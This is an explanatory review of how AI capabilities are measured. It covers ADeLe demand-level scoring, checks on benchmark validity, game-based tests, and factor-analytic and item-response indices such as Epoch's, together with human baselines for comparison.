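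Zhou and colleagues give Llama-3.1-405B's knowledge of natural sciences as an example. The selection rule left 3,785 items at levels 2 to 5. The model answered 62% of them correctly, and the fitted curve put its ability at 4.3.

They then consider what would happen if a tester repeated each of the 699 level-5 items 500 times. Those items would grow from 18% of the test to 99%, and the model's accuracy would fall below 40%. Its success rate at level 5 would stay the same, however, and the fit gives equal weight to every level with at least 100 items, so the curve would not move and the model's ability would still be 4.3.

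A less artificial change gave a similar result. The researchers removed about 62% of the battery, mostly items whose demands closely matched those of other items, and the 15 models' ability profiles stayed nearly the same. This is a fairly easy test to pass, since the remaining items resembled the removed ones.

In the fit, the researchers assume that every system's success rate falls to zero at an imaginary level 20, and they give this assumption half of the total weight. The estimate for a system that still does well at level 5, the top of the scale, therefore depends heavily on that assumption.

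Second, they calculate ability as the area under the curve from level 0 upwards, which is ln(1 + exp(ka))/k. For strong systems, this is almost the same as the 50% point, a. With k = 1 and a = 4.3, the area is 4.31. For weak systems, the area can be much larger than a. With k = 1 and a = 0.5, it is 0.97, almost double. The researchers prefer the area partly because it can never be negative, but "the level at which the system succeeds half the time" only loosely describes a weak system's score.

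### When an item has several high demands

The selection rule excludes items on which another demand is higher, but it allows ties. It therefore treats an item that requires level 4 of scientific knowledge and at most level 1 of everything else the same as an item that requires level 4 of scientific knowledge, logic, attention and two other abilities. The second item is probably much harder. If a system had an 80% chance of meeting each level-4 demand, and the chances were independent, it would succeed on 80% of items with one such demand and 33% of items with five.

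Ties are common. The selections for the five knowledge axes add up to about 24,400 items, but the whole battery contains only 16,108, which means many items must count towards more than one axis. When a system fails one of these items, its score drops on every axis that uses the item, even if the system lacked only one of the abilities.

An ability estimate therefore depends more on the test than the Llama example suggests. Repeating the same hard items doesn't change the estimate, but replacing them with items that are high on more demands probably would. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on how the demands in the battery are correlated, and that the estimates may be poorly calibrated when items are far from pure. A designer could reduce the problem by keeping only items whose other demands are all at least one level below the target, but this would leave fewer items.

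Abilities can also substitute for one another. A model that has memorised a puzzle can solve it without much reasoning, which would make its reasoning score too high. ADeLe has a separate scale for atypicality partly because of such cases.

Zhou and colleagues have some indirect evidence on how much a model's strengths make up for its weaknesses. They estimated a model's chance of meeting each of an item's demands, then combined the chances to predict whether it would succeed. A plain average lets a strength offset a weakness freely, while a geometric mean penalises a very low value much more. A formula between the two predicted best, with an AUROC of 0.757, against 0.741 for the plain average and 0.738 for the geometric mean. This suggests that strengths partly make up for weaknesses, but the differences are small.

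The software around a model can substitute for an ability too. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* gives the example of a monitor that keeps track of things in the background, so the model doesn't have to remember that they still exist. An item's demands therefore depend on the tools the tester allows, and demand ratings made for a model working alone may be too high for an agent.

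### Volume and guessing

ADeLe's volume scale, which reflects how long an item takes, is logarithmic, so each extra level multiplies the time by the same factor.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows the difference between length and reasoning. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The same short procedure works for any number of discs, but n discs require at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. A system that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time would solve a three-disc puzzle (7 moves) more than 99% of the time, but a ten-disc puzzle (1,023 moves) only about 36% of the time.

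*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee and colleagues, 2025) tested models on this puzzle and three others. Success collapsed as the puzzles grew, and the paper concluded that the models' reasoning had serious limits. Zhou and colleagues rated the same puzzles and found that the reasoning demands stayed in a narrow range while volume varied widely. They attribute the collapse mainly to volume.

Their ratings make this explanation plausible, but larger puzzles may also make it harder to keep track of the discs. A tester could separate the two explanations by giving a model 1,023 unrelated single moves and counting the set as correct only if every move is right. If the model did much better on this than on the ten-disc puzzle, length alone could not explain the failure.

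Guessing, by contrast, makes items easier. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's project website, *ADeLe v1.0*, explains that the unguessability score comes from the number of answer options and needs no rubric. The researchers use this score to predict success but don't correct their ability curves for guessing. A system that knows a third of the answers and guesses the rest will get about half right on four-option questions, but it would have to know half the answers to do as well on open questions. The same ability score can therefore reflect less knowledge on an axis with many multiple-choice items, so a designer who wants comparable axes should use a similar mix of formats on each.

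### Do existing benchmarks measure what they claim?

Demand ratings can also show whether a benchmark suits a particular axis. Zhou and colleagues consider a benchmark sensitive to an ability if its items cover a wide range of demand levels for that ability, and specific if the items don't also vary widely in their demands on other abilities. A test consisting only of easy logic puzzles has poor sensitivity, because a good reasoner and an excellent one will both get nearly everything right. A test with logic puzzles at every level has poor specificity if the harder ones also require more knowledge of law and chemistry.

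Both problems are common. The civil service examination in ADeLe is supposed to measure logical reasoning, but its questions also make considerable demands on nearly every other ability. Several tests of reasoning about time stay on topic but cover such a narrow range that they can't detect much improvement.

The ADeLe Team (Zhou et al.) scored 14 benchmarks for validity in 2026. SciBench, a set of university science problems, scored highest, at 40%. Omni-Math scored 33%, ChemLLMBench 25%, and MMLU-Pro and LiveBench's mathematics section 17% each. The other nine scored 0%, including questions from the SAT and LSAT, the US admission tests for university and law school.

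The percentages match what you get by counting the abilities that a benchmark is meant to measure and does measure, then dividing by the number that meet at least one of those conditions. This standard is severe, because a test that was meant to measure reasoning and did, but also measured four other abilities, would score only 20%. A benchmark that scores 0% may still require the abilities it is meant to measure, but with too narrow a range of demands. The researchers also had to translate each benchmark's stated purpose into their own 18 scales, none of which covers reasoning about time. The exact percentages depend on these choices, but the results are good evidence that benchmark names don't reliably describe what the items require.

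The *Nature* supplement shows how this can mislead people. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a mid-sized reasoning model, gets nearly everything right on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. It scores 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH, a set of competition problems, and 13.3% on the hard half. Someone could use the first result to argue that the model can reason and the last to argue that it can't, but the demand ratings explain both. GSM8K requires low levels of reasoning, the easy half of OlymMATH is mostly at level 3, and the hard half is mostly at level 4. This model's success rate drops steeply between levels 3 and 4.

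A harder test doesn't always require more reasoning. GPQA Diamond is the harder subset of GPQA, a set of expert science questions, and AI companies often cite it as a test of reasoning. According to the ratings, it is harder mainly because it requires more specialised knowledge, and it requires slightly less reasoning than the full set.

All these checks rely on someone's judgement of what an item requires. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes a check that uses test results instead. If two sets of items both measure mathematics, systems that do well on one should do well on the other. Scores on the two sets should also correlate more with each other than with scores in, say, history. This second condition is hard to test with language models because larger models tend to do better at everything, so even unrelated tests correlate.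 Both methods are still worth using, since a mistaken rubric would not affect the correlations.

### Writing new items for one ability

Selecting items can't fill a gap when few suitable ones exist. In March 2026, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests in the five areas where Burnell and colleagues saw the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

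Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games, was one of the winners in the executive functions track. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by its co-designer zxsimon, gives several rules for making a game measure a particular ability. The possible situations and moves should be well defined. The game should be easy to learn and require little skill, so that its complexity doesn't hold the player back. It should have one clear winning strategy, and choosing that strategy should depend on the ability being tested. Ideally, a particular wrong strategy should also indicate that the player lacks the ability.

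In the Farm Games, the player needs to collect resources, either by gathering them directly or by spending several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes partway through, and the player may have to abandon the original plan. In one game, Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm that could no longer be finished in time. It called this "a critical mistake", then decided to finish the farm anyway. This failure is informative because the model had evidently understood the situation but still didn't change course.

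The program awards a win as soon as the model switches to the right strategy after the goal changes. The designers did this mainly to reduce computing costs, but it also keeps later mistakes from affecting the score.

The Battle Games isolate a single axis less well. The player has three creatures and must learn by experiment which ones do well against which opponents, and in some versions the pattern later reverses. In one game, Qwen3-30B found an ideal match on its third turn but kept testing the alternatives until about turn 13, when the reversal took effect. It then stuck with what had become a bad choice. zxsimon attributes the loss to both poor working memory and poor flexibility, so the result alone can't separate the two. Five human testers found the games trivial, so the rules are probably not too complicated, although five is a very small sample.

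zxsimon also accepts that Turn Bench neither closely resembles real work nor has been shown to give stable results when the prompt changes. There is a further problem with the Farm Games. Some models lost because they reasoned badly at the start, before the goal had changed, and a simple win rate would count this as a failure of executive function. Adding a version of each game in which the goal stays the same would help. A model that wins this version but loses the original has trouble adapting, while a model that loses both has a more basic problem with the game.

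## Do AI systems have separate abilities, or one general ability?

A suite's scores on ten axes would be redundant, however well made the items, if every model that beat its rivals at mathematics also beat them at law, vision and coding by a similar margin. To find out how far this is true, researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then work out how many underlying dimensions they need to reproduce the scores.

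A single dimension explains much of the variation in language models' test scores, but it works much less well when the data also include people's scores. Researchers disagree about why it works for the models, and the reason matters to a designer deciding whether separate axes are worth adding.

### Finding dimensions in a table of scores

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models, called the first component. The second component is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation while being uncorrelated with the first, and later components follow the same pattern. Each component accounts for a share of the total variance. If the first component's share is very large, the table of scores can be nearly reproduced from one number per model.

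The size of that share depends on how strongly the tests correlate. If there are k tests, all on a common scale, and every pair has the same positive correlation r, the first component's share is:

share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If five tests are uncorrelated, each principal component explains 20% of the variance. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the first component explains 60%, and if every pair has a correlation of 0.8, it explains 84%.

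Factor analysis, which psychologists used to build the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, treats each test score as a mixture of a few shared abilities plus something specific to that test. It is used to explain only the shared part, whereas principal components summarise all the variation, including noise. A test's loading measures how strongly its score depends on one of the abilities. In both methods, researchers have to name the dimensions afterwards by looking at which tests count most towards each one.

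Neither method explains why scores rise together. Among children, for example, height and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age. An analysis of the two would find a strong first component, even though no single ability produces both.

### The evidence for one dominant dimension

Epoch AI compared benchmarks using rank correlations, which measure how similarly two benchmarks order the same models. A value of 1 means the order is identical, and 0 means no relationship. The median across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. Epoch also grouped the benchmarks as mathematics, coding, reasoning or other. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so model rankings were nearly as similar across categories as within them.

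Some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common, which makes their correlations very uncertain. The models' release dates also affect the correlations. One of the benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would put models that far apart in the same order. Epoch notes that a benchmark covering only recent models could rank them differently from other benchmarks.

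Greg Burnham ran a principal component analysis on similar data for Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). The first component explained about half the variance. All its main weights were positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (expert science questions) to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so it looks like general capability. That is less variance than the correlations might suggest, but the analysis covered more varied benchmarks. Burnham filled many gaps in the table using the scores of the five most similar models. This may have made the pattern look neater than it was, because the filled-in scores follow relationships already in the data.

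To check whether the smaller components meant anything, Burnham compared them with components from random data of the same shape. Only the second was borderline significant. Its weights were positive for tests of operating a computer and doing office tasks, and negative for tests of video understanding, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

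### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is fitted

The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes from the start that one dimension is enough. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the difficulty is 1.5 and the slope is 2, a model with a capability of 2.0 should score 73% and one with a capability of 1.0 should score 27%. The slope determines how quickly a benchmark goes from nearly impossible to nearly solved.

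A computer program starts with the same values for every model and benchmark, then adjusts them all to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Even with these gaps, the fit can place an old model and a new one that have never taken the same test on one scale if a third model shares tests with each.

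The zero point and units are arbitrary. For example, adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. The researchers therefore fixed the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, at 0 and its slope at 1. Epoch AI's public index is rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI also publishes curves that convert an index value into expected scores on particular benchmarks. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, because modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals in both. A gain from 130 to 140 need not be the same increase in ability as a gain from 150 to 160.

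The predictions are fairly good. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fit accounts for an average of 81% of the variation between models. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. On GeoBench, which requires recognising places from images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. According to the paper, this is weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things.

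The index also depends on how people happen to group questions into benchmarks. If Epoch split one benchmark into two similar halves, its questions would have about twice as much influence on the result.

### One deep ability, or many that improve together?

Burnham offers two explanations for the dominant dimension. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by improving that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. The scores still rise together because customers want all of these abilities, so developers work on all of them.

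The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, so a correlation table can't settle the question. Burnham regards the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and computer use and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. The large sums that developers spend on specialised training data are also evidence for that world, although training on such data might still improve other abilities.

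One possible test is to check whether the general dimension predicts scores on an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for. If it does, that favours the deep explanation. Burnham sees two obstacles. Outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks also tend to get more attention when the best models do badly on them, so the ones people hear about are not a fair sample.

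A developer could test this more directly by giving each copy of a model extra training in a single skill, such as chess or contract law, and measuring how its other skills change. Broad improvement would suggest a shared ability. If only the trained skill improved, that would suggest the correlations between benchmarks come more from companies improving many skills at once.

Psychologists have had a similar argument about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that scores on different mental tests were positively correlated and proposed a general intelligence, g. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that the correlations could also arise if the tests drew on overlapping samples of many small processes. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes between g as a statistical summary and g as a cause of good performance. The evidence for g as a summary is strong in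 both people and language models, but it doesn't establish that g causes good performance.

### Is the general dimension getting weaker?

Krakauer examined whether the dominant dimension changed as models developed, using published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Only 42% of the model-benchmark combinations had a score. Eight benchmarks shared enough models to compare every pair, and all 28 correlations were positive, averaging 0.82.

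Krakauer had complete results for 19 models on five benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition problems), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance in their scores. It typically accounts for 40–60% in tests of people, and it accounted for 66% in an earlier study of 591 language models by Ilić and Gignac, which Krakauer cites.

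Newer models tend to do better at everything, so some of that 90% could reflect release dates. To check this, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model was above or below it. Models that were unusually good for their release date on one benchmark were usually good for their date on the others too. All ten correlations were still positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component still explained 77% of the variance.

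This is the most useful result in the paper, because it rules out the simplest explanation for the general dimension. It doesn't rule out the contingent world, since a company with more money, data and computing power than its competitors could beat the trend on every benchmark by working on each separately.

Krakauer then divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis with four benchmarks, leaving out GPQA Diamond:

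| Period | Models | Variance in the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer interprets the decline as specialisation. A second dimension seems to separate deep search, where reasoning models excel, from broad recall.

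The paper acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second dimension. Four models with random scores on four tests would put about 60% of the variance in the first component on average, so a result of 64% is weak evidence either way. Three of the four benchmarks were also close to saturation by then, and a test on which every model scores about 95% can't correlate strongly with any other test. When Krakauer added models one at a time without dropping the older ones, the first component always explained at least 90% of the variance.

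Krakauer also removed the first component from the five-benchmark data. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, which Krakauer treats as evidence of specialised abilities beneath the general one. But when five tests contribute about equally to a component, removing it forces the average correlation to about −0.25, because the leftover scores must roughly cancel out. The individual pairs are more informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond stayed positively correlated (0.59), as did GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53), while GSM8K and GPQA Diamond had a strong negative correlation (−0.80). This suggests that hard reasoning and routine execution are partly separate, although 19 models are a small sample.

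### A version of the index with four axes

A single dimension fits less well when people are included. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added human baselines to Epoch's scale and found that it needed more axes to show that models had not overtaken experts at everything. Skilled people outside their own field solve 98% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI, a test of working out unfamiliar rules, but score only 22% on GPQA Diamond, which is slightly worse than guessing. Many models show the opposite pattern, so no single ranking of difficulty can fit both groups.

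A follow-up in September 2026 therefore extended the index to four axes with multidimensional item response theory. Each test-taker m, whether a model or a group of people, has four abilities θ. Each benchmark b has four loadings a, which say how much each ability counts, as well as a difficulty d and a guessing floor g. The expected score is:

expected score(m, b) = g_b + (1 − g_b) × σ(a_b1 θ_m1 + a_b2 θ_m2 + a_b3 θ_m3 + a_b4 θ_m4 − d_b)

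Suppose a puzzle benchmark has a loading of 2 on the first ability, 0.5 on the second and 0 on the others, with a difficulty of 1 and no guessing. A test-taker whose first two abilities are 1 and 0 should score 73%, and one whose first two are 0 and 1 should score 38%. On a benchmark with the first two loadings swapped, their scores would swap too. The one-axis index can only predict that the same test-taker does better on both benchmarks.

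Adding the terms lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation never converged. A compromise between the two converged only under heavy constraints and made worse predictions. These results mainly reflect a limitation of the data, and don't show that a strong memory can replace reasoning.

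Only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the average test-taker had about six scores. Many sets of abilities and loadings could explain so few scores equally well, so repeated runs of the same calculation found different axes. The researchers therefore added two assumptions, known in statistics as priors. The first was a strict ordering of people, which the data could not override. A domain expert, for example, had to be at least as good as a skilled generalist on every axis. The second was a mild expectation, which the data could override, that each release in a model family would improve on the previous one, with larger gains after longer gaps.

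The researchers compared versions by estimating how well each would predict a known score if that score had been left out. They summed the log probabilities each version assigned to the true scores, so a higher total means better predictions. The table shows how far the other versions' totals fell below the final version's.

| Version | Shortfall in prediction | Did the runs agree on the axes? |
|---|---|---|
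| One axis | 1,000 ± 33 | Yes |
| Three axes, both assumptions | 191 ± 14 | No |
| Four axes, no assumptions | 107 ± 18 | No |
| Four axes, human ordering only | 109 ± 17 | No |
| Four axes, both assumptions | 0 | Yes |

The gain over one axis is about 30 times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be noise. Three axes already give most of that gain, and the table doesn't rule out five. The assumption about model families improved the predictions, but the ordering of people did not help at all.

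This is better evidence for separate abilities than Burnham's borderline second component, but the test was fairly easy. The statistical model had to predict a missing score for a test-taker and a benchmark that both had other scores in the data. The researchers also counted each reasoning-effort setting of an AI model as a separate test-taker, so the data sometimes still contained a near-copy of the missing score. Some of the gain probably comes from separating people from machines, which would matter less to someone comparing two language models.

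### What the four axes measure

The researchers based each axis's name on the benchmarks that depended most on that axis and least on the others. For Fluid Intelligence, these were mainly ARC-AGI, its successor ARC-AGI-2, and VPCT, a test of visual physics. For Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning, they were FrontierMath and questions about biology and chemistry. For Agentic Capabilities, they were long practical tasks, including the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index and the programming problems in SWE-Bench Pro.

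The fourth axis, Legacy QA, comes from older question-answering tests such as OpenBookQA and BoolQ. People appear to score higher than the best models on it only because data are missing. No frontier model had taken the eight benchmarks that define the axis most clearly, so the recent models' positions came from the assumptions. Testers had last used those benchmarks on models from mid-2024 or earlier, many of which already scored around 90%. The axis may largely reflect when testers used a benchmark, so giving it a name like "basic comprehension" could mislead.

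The comparison with people also depended on the run. Six of the ten runs agreed with one another, and the other four placed the human groups elsewhere. These were the positions of the best models in late August 2026:

| Axis | In six runs | In the other four runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | Above average people, near skilled generalists, below experts | Below average people |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | Above every human group | Above every human group |
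| Agentic Capabilities | Near skilled generalists | Close to passing every human group |
| Legacy QA | Below people, but untested | Below people, but untested |

All ten runs found the same four axes, but on the agentic axis the human groups moved by an average of 2.71 units between the two sets of runs. Both sets explained the scores equally well, so the data can't determine whether the best models were better or worse than an average person at abstract puzzles, or how close they were to experts at agentic work. Only a handful of human measurements support the agentic axis, and more would help settle the matter.

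The scientific result is much firmer. Experts got 81% on GPQA Diamond and the best model got 95%. On a test of chemistry knowledge relevant to weapons, experts got 43% and the best model got 81%. But every model since 2023 scored above the human groups on this axis, including models that were plainly bad at doing science. The researchers attribute this to the benchmarks, which reward broader recall of a field than any individual expert could have.

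### Do the dimensions depend on who takes the test?

The ADeLe Team objects to using factor analysis to find AI abilities. The team argues that the method works for people because the structure of human abilities is stable and psychologists spent decades assembling varied tests, and that neither is true for AI. If every model in the pool has an ability, or none does, the models don't differ on it and the analysis can't detect it. The analysis may therefore find an ability in one pool of models and miss it in another.

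Published results conflict. One 2023 study found three factors, interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while another that year found only one. Burnham found two components in 2025. Zhou and colleagues think the 2023 studies most likely disagreed because they used different models, although the studies appeared only a few months apart. The choice of tests also matters, and the ADeLe Team notes that Burnham's tests were mostly about reasoning and mathematics.

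The team adds that it is inconsistent to believe both that language models have one to three abilities and that their abilities are jagged. This part of the objection is weaker. Suppose every model is excellent at recalling facts, mediocre at planning and poor at tracking objects, and newer models are somewhat better at all three. Each model's profile is very uneven, but the models differ along only one dimension. A factor analysis would correctly find one factor, but that would not mean the models were equally good at everything. This also helps explain why adding people to the table made extra axes necessary, because people's strengths and weaknesses are in different places from the models'.

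Users of these methods can reply that dependence on the pool is acceptable if the aim is to compare the models in it. They can also measure the dependence, as Krakauer did by leaving out one model at a time and checking how much the first component changed direction. With four benchmarks, removing any single model turned it by at most 0.2 degrees. With five, removing DeepSeek V3 turned it by almost 6 degrees, which is still small. Changes of this size would hardly affect general scores, though the smaller components could be less stable. To keep scores comparable over time, designers can also reuse the loadings and difficulties from one fit for later models.

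Defining abilities in advance avoids some of these problems, because an item's demand level doesn't depend on which models attempt it. But it leaves part of the judgement to the people who write the definitions, and the ability estimates still depend on the items in the battery. The ADeLe Team says the initial choice of taxonomy is not very important, provided researchers then test how well it explains and predicts results. The same test is a reasonable standard for extracted factors.

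### Predicting which items a model will fail

Zhou and colleagues' main evidence comes from programs they trained to use an item's demand levels to predict whether a language model would succeed on it. They trained one program for each of 15 language models and compared these programs with two alternatives that used the question's wording instead. One was a fine-tuned language model, Llama-3.1-8B, and the other used word embeddings, which represent the meanings of words as lists of numbers.

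The measure was again AUROC, the chance that a program ranks an item the model got right above one it got wrong. A model's average accuracy gives every item the same chance of success, so it scores 0.5, no better than a coin toss. These are averages across the 15 models, with more weight for the more accurate ones:

| Basis for the prediction | New items from familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Unfamiliar benchmarks |
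|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Wording, fine-tuned language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Wording, embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| Average accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On familiar tasks, the demand levels did no better than the fine-tuned model, but training with them took four seconds on a laptop chip, compared with 300 hours on a specialised chip for the fine-tuned model. The demand levels' advantage in performance grew as the items became less familiar. The embeddings did slightly worse than chance on unfamiliar benchmarks, presumably because the associations they had learned with particular topics no longer held.

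The chances of success predicted from the demand levels were also close to the actual success rates. They differed by an average of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and about 4 points on unfamiliar benchmarks.

The drop in AUROC on unfamiliar benchmarks was largest for reasoning models. It fell from 0.853 to 0.710 for OpenAI's o1, but only from 0.882 to 0.826 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the battery, which had few items hard enough to challenge the best models and didn't cover every combination of demands. This seriously limits the method's use today, because current models are much stronger than o1.

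These results show that knowing what an item demands is useful. They are weaker evidence that models have many separate abilities, because average accuracy is an easy baseline to beat. Even if models had only one ability and each item had a single difficulty rating, a program could predict that a model would be more likely to fail the harder items, and its AUROC could be well above 0.5. The program also learns directly from the model's past successes and failures, without using the ability profile that a reader would see.

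A fairer test would compare 18 demand levels with one good rating of overall difficulty for each item. The closest evidence is the earlier comparison for GPT-4o, in which volume, atypicality and unguessability gave fairly good predictions by themselves. Adding the cognitive and knowledge scales improved the predictions, but a single difficulty rating that took those scales into account might give much of the same improvement.

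### Predicting which model will do better

A single capability score predicts a model's time horizon well. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted a straight line between its capability scores and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models, then tested it on the rest. The line accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

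So a general score can predict fairly well which of two models will do better on a new set of tasks, but it doesn't show which tasks either will fail. A profile should be more useful for choosing a model if the models have different strengths and the jobs require different strengths.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (August 2026) gives an example in which models' abilities are neither strongly separate nor strongly unified. It estimated eight abilities for three Google models and three OpenAI models, then combined these estimates with employees' ratings of which abilities mattered for 18 work activities. Each suitability score was a weighted geometric mean of a model's estimated abilities.

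Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities, and Gemini 3 Flash was consistently second. The other four models were close together, and their order changed a little between activities. For example, GPT-4o mini ranked highest of the four for building rapport, because it was relatively good at language and social cognition. An employer who only wanted to know which model to buy would have learned almost as much from one overall score.

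The ranking was stable because the six profiles had similar shapes. All the models were strong in general knowledge, language and social cognition and weak in object permanence and reasoning about how to use objects. The two leading models differed from the rest mainly in planning and integrating information, both of which almost every activity required. The employees also gave similar weights to most activities. The result might have differed with more specialised models or jobs, or with a battery that tested planning and tool use more thoroughly.

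The low scores may exaggerate the weaknesses. The average score was 5.59 for general knowledge and 0.29 for object permanence, but the rubrics don't ensure that a given level is equally demanding on every scale. The estimates for object permanence and reasoning about objects were also hard to separate from other abilities. Comparing two models on the same axis is therefore safer than comparing one model's scores across axes.

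The researchers checked their method on 20 simulated systems whose true abilities they knew. The estimated shapes of the profiles correlated at 0.92 with the true ones. Overall levels correlated at only 0.12 when the researchers analysed each system separately, because high abilities and a strict baseline could produce the same results as lower abilities and a lenient one. The correlation rose to 0.98 when they assumed that all the systems shared one baseline. Even a method that defines its abilities in advance may therefore need to analyse a group of systems together to put their scores on a common scale.

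With the shared baseline, the method correctly ranked two simulated systems by suitability 90% of the time. This test is optimistic because the researchers used the same assumptions to create the simulated results and to analyse them. They did not check the scores against success at real work, and they describe the scores as a way to choose candidates for a pilot.

A stronger test would use models with nearly equal overall scores but different ability profiles. Before seeing any results, the researchers would use the profiles to predict which model would do better on tasks that mainly require planning and which on tasks that mainly require social understanding. The overall scores alone would predict similar results on both kinds of task, so correct predictions would be evidence that the profiles add information.

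## What should a score on an axis be compared with?

A designer can express an axis score in four units: the percentage of items a system got right, its position among other models, its position among people, or the level of demand it can usually meet. Suppose a system takes a test of planning. All four statements in this table could be true of it:

| Unit | Example | What could change the score without any change in the system |
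|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct | It got 70% of the items right | Easier or harder items |
| Position among models | It came third out of 21 models | New models |
| Position among people | It did better than 85% of a human sample | A different group of people |
| Demand level | It succeeds about half the time on items at level 4 | A rewritten rubric, or items with different side demands |

A percentage is the simplest unit, but it describes only the items in the test. The ADeLe Team points out that using it to judge a system assumes that the test resembles the system's eventual use, which is unlikely for general-purpose AI. A system may also have some of the ability but score 0%, or score 100% and still have a lot to learn. If scores level off near 100%, the test may not have enough hard items.

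A model's rank among other models is useful for choosing between them, but it is a poor measure of progress. Gregory Lewis gives an example in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (August 2026). If a company releases an improvement in 100 small steps, the top rank rises by 100 places, but if it releases the same improvement in a single model, the top rank rises by only one.

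Elo ratings, which come from chess, avoid this problem because the gap between two ratings corresponds to a chance of winning. A lead of 100 points means about a 64% chance, whatever the two ratings are. Testers can treat a benchmark as a series of such contests, but the ratings still describe only who tends to win. Epoch's capability index also compares models only with one another, so *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, a paper from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, adds groups of people to it.

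### DeepMind's human baseline

Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same tasks as the AI system to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States. They want the sample to cover a wide range of human ability. They limit it to adults with this education because they also want to know how systems would cope with real-world situations, which often require abilities that people develop fully only as adults and through formal education. Where many adults left school earlier, this sample would probably score higher than the average for all adults.

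The people and the system would get the same instructions, worked examples (if any), response format and external tools. Tools can change what a task measures. If a system can search the internet during a test of memory for historical events, the test measures its ability to search. Letting people search too would make the comparison fair, but the test still wouldn't measure memory.

Some abilities, such as a language model's direct perception of text, have no exact human equivalent. For text perception, the researchers suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it.

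The researchers would then score every person, as well as the system, on each axis and find the system's percentile among the people. They describe three possible profiles:

- A system below the human median on at least one axis has a significant weakness and will probably struggle in some real-world situations.
- A system above the median on all ten axes will probably do well in many real-world situations.
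- A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample on any axis.

The second profile is harder to achieve than it may sound. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities are correlated, so the real share would be larger, but still well below half. A system with this profile would be more consistent than most of the people it was compared with.

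Even the third profile would not show that a system could match the best human experts, because a practical sample would probably miss many of them. The researchers considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample on every axis, but it is hard to quantify the uncertainty around a maximum. Even the top 1% of a 500-person sample is only five people.

Burnell and colleagues name three main sources of uncertainty in a system's scores. The first is task quality, since badly written prompts or a narrow set of tasks can make results less informative. The second is construct validity, which suffers if the tasks require abilities other than the one being tested or the system has seen the answers. The third is randomness in the system's output, which can produce very different results on repeated runs of the same task, especially one with many steps.

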